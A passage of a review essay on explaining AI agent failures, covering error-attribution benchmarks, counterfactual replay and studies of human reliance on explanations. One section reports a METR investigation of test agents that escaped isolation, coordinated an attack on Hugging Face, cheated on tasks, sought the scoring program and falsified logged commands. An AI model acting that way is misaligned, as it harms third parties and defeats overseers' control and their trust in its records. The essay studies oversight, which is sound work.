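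Human evaluators then rated 97% of the full method's explanations positively for overall quality, compared with 55% of those based on reports written in one go and 31% of the direct ones. They judged 46% of the direct explanations unfaithful to the trace, but none of the full method's. They still thought 73% of the direct explanations contained the essential information, so an explanation can seem complete while misdescribing what the agent did.

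An AI judge was much more lenient than people, giving a poor overall rating to only 11 of the 33 explanations that they had rated poorly. It did better when it could compare an explanation with the full method's report, identifying 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful. A company that relies on a language model to check its explanations should therefore give the model a reliable reference for comparison.

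These results are good evidence that checking a long trace step by step works better than asking a small model to summarise it. They don't show that a stronger model would need step-by-step checking. The human evaluation covered only 12 questions, and answering questions leaves a more orderly trace than booking travel or fetching a first-aid kit.

### Faithful to what?

Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it agrees with the trace. Unlike Jacovi and Goldberg, they don't require it to reflect the process that produced the behaviour. An explanation that cites the €180 price can therefore count as faithful even if the agent would have bought whichever flight was listed first.

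The "ungrounded" label also doesn't explain why the agent failed to check whether the ticket was refundable. The agent may have forgotten that it had to be, assumed that all tickets are, or decided that the price mattered more. A developer would fix each problem differently, and the agent's chain of thought may not reveal which one occurred. The label is still useful to the customer, who can complain that the agent spent the money without checking.

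### Looking for the decisive error

When a run fails, its developers usually want to know which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this question a precise form. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

where τ′ is the same run with a correct action at step t and suitably adjusted actions afterwards. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This is the difference-making idea from Halpern and Pearl applied to a single step.

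The definition can be hard to apply. Searching only for refundable fares would have saved the booking, and so would checking the terms before paying. If the unrestricted search counts as a mistake, it is the decisive error because it came first, although many people would blame the agent for paying without checking.

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to create the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together. Three experts spent more than 84 hours deciding which agent and which step were responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. Nobody corrected the chosen steps and reran the systems, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened.

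The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model that read the whole log at once identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases. A model that read one step at a time, stopping when it noticed a mistake, found the exact step in 14.2% of cases. This was the best result of any method for finding the step, but picking one at random would have succeeded in about 12%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method found the step in close to 0% of cases.

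*TRAIL* (2025) instead tests whether models can find every error in a trace. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 148 traces with 841 annotated errors, or about 5.7 per trace. Annotators recorded each error's type, location, evidence and impact. Some traces come from agents that researched questions on the web, and the longer ones come from an agent that fixed software. According to Vineis and colleagues' summary of the original result, leading models were unreliable at finding and diagnosing the errors.

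A typical trace contains so many errors that some failed runs probably have no single decisive one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) mentions several studies that describe a single labelled step as poorly defined.

### Better scores and easier shortcuts

Finding the exact step from a log is still difficult. In *DeFA* (2026), the method of reading one step at a time found it in 22% to 27% of the Who&When cases, depending on the model. It came within three steps in about 60% of cases, but many of the logs have at most ten steps, which makes it easier to get that close.

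High scores on such tests can also be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always blaming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. The same rule did little better than chance on failures where researchers could confirm the decisive step by rerunning the agent. A model could therefore score well by learning where annotators tend to put the label, without learning what causes failures.

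A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids relying on opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only those that failed as a result. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. However, a deliberately inserted error may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes by itself.

### Changing one step and running the agent again

Labels based on a finished trace, like the flags in Chaduvula and colleagues' airline experiment, can't establish what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test this by changing that thing and letting the agent continue.

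ReplayRCA scores explanations of agents' failures in a simulated back office for an online shop, where the agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The researchers built the simulation and collected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps, in which an agent had failed repeatedly at the same task. A second model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The simulation then returns to the moment before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue on its own.

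An agent might succeed on a second try without any help, so the researchers also return to the same moment and repeat the agent's original action. They call this the placebo. The score is

ρ = (1/k) Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y(t, aₜ)

where a′ is the replacement action at step t, aₜ is the original action, and Y is 1 if the run then succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each sum covers k = 5 continuations. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and in one of five after the placebo, the score is 80% − 20%, or 60 percentage points.

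Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of the 13 models, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. The top score is much more encouraging than the Who&When results, although the two measures aren't comparable. There were five failures that no model repaired. When a strong model had to intervene at the last step, it scored 17.1 points lower than when it could choose the step, so blaming the last step no longer worked.

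This is good evidence that models can find ways to rescue failed runs in this simulation. However, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, an effective repair doesn't necessarily identify the earliest cause. If the booking agent had been able to cancel the ticket free of charge within a day, a model could rescue the booking by adding a cancellation, but the missing cancellation wouldn't explain why the agent bought the wrong ticket.

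Explaining a failure afterwards also differs from preventing it. In another test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but was the weakest live supervisor of the five models tested.

### What exactly should change?

Replay can also test explanations that concern what the agent read or remembered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to alter the history an agent sees while keeping its surroundings the same:

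- Correct an error in the history. If the booking agent's notes wrongly describe the fare as refundable, remove the claim and see whether the agent still pays.
- Keep the words but change their apparent source, for example by presenting the agent's own note as a message from the customer.
- Replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length, to check whether the length alone matters.
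- Insert an error that wasn't there and see whether the agent makes the same mistake.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. This supports the explanation that a model may leave an error uncorrected partly because the error appears to be its own. Reading the trace alone could not establish that cause.

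These tests can give odd results if the agent has already changed its surroundings. Suppose the researchers remove the false note after the agent has paid. The agent now has an accurate history but still owns a non-refundable ticket. To find out what difference the note made overall, they need to start from a point before the payment.

### When the world won't go back

Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated shop exactly. Before changing anything, their software repeated every recorded action and checked that each response was identical to the original. Investigators can't count on restoring a booking website this way. By the time they look into a failure, the flight may have sold out, the price may have changed, and the airline may have redesigned the page. If the agent succeeds on the second attempt, the changes to the website may be the reason.

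Small omissions can make a replay inaccurate, even in a simulation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They then restored each state and ran a fixed series of actions, without a language model. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time.

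Some replays differed from the original run because the researchers had saved the environment but not its position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools would fail. The saved states had passed an identity check, and five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the error. After the researchers saved this position too, every replay matched the original.

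The differences never changed the final result, because the fixed actions included retrying when a tool failed. The experiment therefore can't show how often bad replays lead to wrong explanations, but it does show why researchers should compare an unaltered replay with the original run before they change anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of such a measurement for earlier methods for language-model agents.

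Researchers may be unable to reproduce a run exactly when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the same input can produce different outputs. They can then run the altered and unaltered versions many times and compare how often each fails. This accounts for random variation, but not for changes to a website since the original run.

They could instead play back the website's recorded responses. But if the altered agent opens the refund terms that the original agent skipped, the recording contains no page to show it. In an open environment, a replay is therefore most reliable when the altered agent stays close to what the original did, which limits the explanations a replay can test.

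### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why.

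For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and unedited chains of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. METR also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

To infer the agents' motives, the investigators had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. These analysts, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could give each agent several motives:

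| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their work, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software their task required them to break into | 25 |
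| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts also assigned each agent a main motive, which was to understand or gain access to the scoring program for about 60% of agents and to find solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. METR concluded that the attack seemed motivated mainly by the wish to understand the scoring program, not to steal answers.

That wish rested on a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating. But they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Explaining the attack therefore requires knowing what the agents believed about the scoring, as well as how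 it really worked.

### How certain is that explanation?

METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones. It didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might look for other agents' records either to learn how the scoring worked or to copy a solution.

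The analysts also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make that agent's motives look better than they were. About 5% of the agents involved had also run on this model. METR saw no case of an analyst lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

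The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their chains of thought, which can omit things that influenced their actions, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, so they had less reason to look for legitimate solutions. One agent that coordinated much of the work appeared to lose interest in the attack after others found no link between the software it was trying to replace and Hugging Face. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

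A stronger test would be to return an agent to the moment before it joined, tell it that nothing would check its transcript, and see whether it still took part. The investigators couldn't do this for about 95% of the agents, because those had run on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. Even with the model, they would have had to reconstruct the message board and everything else the agent could see.

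The investigators' other main conclusion, that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, rests on direct statements in the transcripts. They checked this with automated searches of samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough to show that such recognition occurred but not exactly how common it was.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings.

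The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour. An account of that would be a model explanation in Sheh and Monteath's terms. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Records that make reconstruction possible

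According to Canale and Soulis, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) shows that complete traces and reproducible environments make it easier to find the responsible step. The experiments and the Hugging Face case suggest what a useful record has to include:

- **Sources.** The log should separate what the agent wrote from what its tools returned. Otherwise a reader may mistake the agent's guess that a fare is refundable for information from the airline.
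- **Times.** METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate them, using 20 exact times from OpenAI to check their method.
- **Communication.** A transcript can show that an agent joined a project without showing who asked it to. The investigators relied heavily on matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.
- **Surroundings.** A replay needs the files, databases and web pages the agent used, along with less obvious details such as the position in a sequence of random numbers.
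- **Gaps.** METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without such a check, readers can't tell whether something is missing from the log because it never happened.

The agent must also be unable to alter the log. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified actions, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. A method that explains an agent's actions from its trace, such as that of Vineis and colleagues, would base a clear explanation on a false entry and cite that entry correctly.

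Keeping the model also matters, because nobody can replay a run without it. OpenAI had good reason to shut down a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it also barred its own researchers from using the model, and so gave up the most direct way to test why the model had joined the attack.

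## Can people make good use of the explanations they receive?

A customer who learns that an agent bought a ticket without evidence that it was refundable still has to decide whether to cancel it. Even a faithful explanation is of little use if it doesn't help people make better decisions. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

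Asking people whether they trust a system doesn't measure how well they use its explanations. Suppose an employee at a travel company reviews 100 bookings proposed by an AI agent, 60 of which meet the customers' requirements.

| | Good bookings accepted | Bad bookings accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 42 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 58 | 42 + 24 = 66 |
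| With explanations | 51 of 60 | 25 of 40 | 76 | 51 + 15 = 66 |

The explanations make the employee much more trusting, and she might well say they helped. But she doesn't make more correct decisions than before, and nine more customers get a bad booking.

If 95 of the 100 bookings had been good, accepting at the same higher rates would have raised her correct decisions from about 70 to about 83. Accepting all 100 without reading them would have given her 95.

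### Beer reviews and law-school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this problem in earlier research. In one experiment they cite, people looking for deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI system's help. The AI system alone was right 87.0% of the time, so involving people made the results less accurate. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

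The study had 1,626 online participants. About two thirds judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants with AI assistance saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Some of them also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the LSAT questions.

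On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted phrases supporting the recommendation were right 88% of the time. In none of the three tasks did explanations significantly improve accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence, even when a person had chosen the phrases to highlight.

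In the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But with book reviews, the explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes themselves.

The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Yet in the beer task, 70% of participants found the AI's assistance useful when it included explanations with phrases chosen by a person, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

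The participants also found out after each review whether they had been right. Someone supervising an agent in an unfamiliar place often gets no such feedback, so they may find it even harder to learn when to trust the agent.

### Explanations and sources from a language model

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 adults in the United States. Participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

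The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. "Explanation" here means details that support the answer, whether or not they describe how a model reached it.

| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
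| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

An explanation made people more likely to adopt Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. It also made them more confident. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised their average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7, although their accuracy fell. Only 28% said they would ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer that came with an explanation, compared with 65% for a wrong answer without one. This is bad for someone supervising an agent, because a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

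Sources alone led to the highest average accuracy, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 74% of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. If they accepted every answer, they would get 90% right. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people would treat a more reliable model differently.

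### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Sources probably helped because some people used them. When Theta was wrong, participants were correct 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they were given sources but opened none. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful in general. These sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links a language model provides.

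Participants also took longer when they checked, spending about two minutes on a question if they opened a source and one minute if they didn't. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the experiment. People may therefore check less when nobody is watching than think-aloud studies suggest.

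Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so participants could have spotted those mistakes from the text alone. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were correct 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it didn't. But this comparison rests on only three questions with contradictions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. It's also discouraging that about 70% of participants still accepted an answer that its own explanation had refuted.

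These results suggest that an explanation can help people reject a wrong answer if checking the explanation takes less effort than finding the answer themselves. A link to the fare's refund terms would give the booking agent's customer an easy way to check the agent's choice, which even a well-written paragraph about why the flight is a good choice would not.

### When people can't check the answer

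Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose a task in which checking was very hard. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 participants in each of five groups:

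| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that only arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full chain of thought made just as many correct judgements, though they did so by accepting more answers. Each rejection rate is also based on only about 100 judgements, so the difference between 53% and 47% could easily be due to chance.

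The researchers also say that chains of thought and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the full chain of thought and 43.9% for the one-sided argument. These explanations made people accept more answers, but most of the additional ones were right.

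Presenting arguments on both sides is still promising, especially since Bansal and colleagues also found that it made people less likely to agree with an unsure AI, but it needs a larger experiment. A summary of the model's reasoning may be less useful. *Explaining Too Much?*, a study of 559 people by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, found that participants who saw a summary beside the answer solved LSAT-style problems about as well as those who saw only the answer.

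### The illusion of explainability

People may also think they understand a system better than they do. Vineis and colleagues cite a 2026 warning by Ehsan and colleagues that showing a chain of thought can create an "illusion of explainability". According to this view, showing people the text isn't enough, and designers should check whether they have understood something useful.

This illusion can arise without anyone intending it. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, distinguish unintended harmful effects from features designed to manipulate users. A developer might display an agent's reasoning to be open, and users might then stop checking its work.

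The experiments provide some support for the warning. Theta's explanations made people more confident in wrong answers, as a false sense of understanding would. But Palod's participants rated chains of thought and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though the full chains made them accept more answers. So a long chain of thought may persuade people by looking thorough, without making them feel they understand it.

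Studies that only ask people how well they understand can't detect an illusion of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 when a language model explained visualisations of an AI system's decisions, and their trust rose too. The understanding ratings would look the same if participants had only felt better informed.

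### Supervising an agent over many steps

None of these experiments tested people supervising an agent through a long task. A person can consider an answer to a logic question in a minute, but *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents' reasoning traces are usually too long for people to review. Jang and Sundar suspect that displaying too many steps may make users less willing to supervise. That may be one reason many users of coding agents approve actions without looking closely.

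Supervisors also need information that an explanation of a single answer doesn't include. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the outline of a workshop on explaining agents, mentions the chain of actions a step could trigger, the risks involved and the reasons for delays. A customer who approves a booking, for example, may not realise that the agent will then cancel an existing reservation to avoid a clash.

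Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that companies often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the authority or resources to supervise those agents effectively. Users may then take the blame for failures that others helped to cause. An explanation could make this worse if it lets a company blame a user for missing a warning buried in a long log that the user could access.

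### Predicting what the system will do next

People who can't read everything have to decide which tasks to delegate to an agent and when to pay attention, so they need to predict what it will do in new situations. Simulatability measures how well an explanation helps them do this, which makes it a better measure for open environments than whether they accepted a particular answer.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed a test of language models' explanations called counterfactual simulatability. A person sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then predicts the output for a different input or says that they can't tell. An explanation is precise if these predictions match what the model does. It is general if it also shows how the model handles inputs the person hasn't seen.

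These aims can conflict. Suppose people must predict which door the office robot will try first in 100 unfamiliar corridors. The explanation "I look for signs that read 'Supplies'" lets them make 20 predictions, of which 19 are right. "I try labelled rooms before unlabelled ones" lets them make 80, of which 64 are right. The broader explanation is less precise (80% instead of 95%), but it produces more than three times as many correct predictions. It also produces 16 wrong ones instead of one, which matters if people act on them without watching the robot.

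People can often predict a system's behaviour with no explanation at all, so researchers need a comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in two phases:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is whoever makes the prediction, x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, and x′ is the new input. The explanation, e, appears only in the second phase. If the share of correct predictions rises from 70% to 78%, the explanation has added eight percentage points. Without the first phase, researchers might credit the explanation with the full 78%. One of the experiments with simulated rescue agents included a similar comparison.

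The choice of test cases can distort such results. If the robot tries the nearest door in 90 of the 100 corridors, someone who always predicts the nearest door will be right 90% of the time, so even a perfect explanation can improve accuracy by only ten percentage points. If every corridor has a labelled door at the far end, the explanation "I follow signs" will lead to correct predictions even if the robot ignores signs and always goes to the end of the corridor. A good test would include corridors with the sign near the entrance, where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

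The 2026 test also keeps the context the same and changes only the question, which is like asking what the robot would do on another errand in the same building. That's reasonable for a question-answering model, but an agent in an open environment also needs testing in buildings its explanation wasn't based on.

People can predict what an AI system will do and still make poor decisions with it. Bansal et al. warn that how well people guess a model's output may be a misleading measure of how well they would work with it. The colleague might correctly predict that the robot will go to the storeroom but not know that the storeroom is locked.

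### Could a full explanation ever be understandable?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems won't be able to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people won't understand some of the explanations the systems can give. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unexplainability to mean that, for certain decisions, no explanation can be both "100% accurate and comprehensible".

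A complete explanation of a decision would have to include everything that contributed to it. For a large neural network, that could mean billions of numbers, which nobody could follow. An explanation short enough to follow must leave most of them out, so it is incomplete. Yampolskiy also suggests that understanding an algorithm takes a minimum level of intelligence, so the problem could get worse as systems become more capable than people.

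But an incomplete explanation can still be accurate. "The storeroom was locked" leaves out nearly everything about the robot's trip without saying anything false. To answer the colleague's question, the explanation only has to identify what made the difference. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) likewise challenge the assumption that explaining AI means opening up its inner workings, a task that is increasingly difficult with language models.

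This reply works only if the difference is small enough to describe. Suppose a model picks one route over another because of 10,000 weak influences, and changing any ten of them would not have changed its choice. Then even the question "why this route rather than that one?" has no answer that is both short and true. The difference may also involve a concept that people don't have. So Yampolskiy is probably right about some decisions, but this doesn't show how many such decisions there are or whether they are the ones people most need to understand.

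People can also check some claims without understanding how a system arrived at them. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying. People can check some explanations in the same way. The colleague can cover the "Supplies" sign and see whether the robot still goes to the storeroom, without understanding its neural network.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people can benefit from verified outputs without understanding how the system produced them, just as patients rely on medical expertise without understanding how a drug works. This is sensible when someone knows what to verify. But *Research with AI Agents* points out that automated verification requires somebody to specify the expected behaviour.

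The booking agent's customer can check the destination, the price and the refund terms, but those checks won't reveal whether the agent also sent a copy of the customer's passport to an unreliable seller. The comparison with medicine has a similar weakness. Researchers can test a drug on many patients with the same illness before a doctor prescribes it, whereas a general-purpose agent may be attempting a task for the first time.
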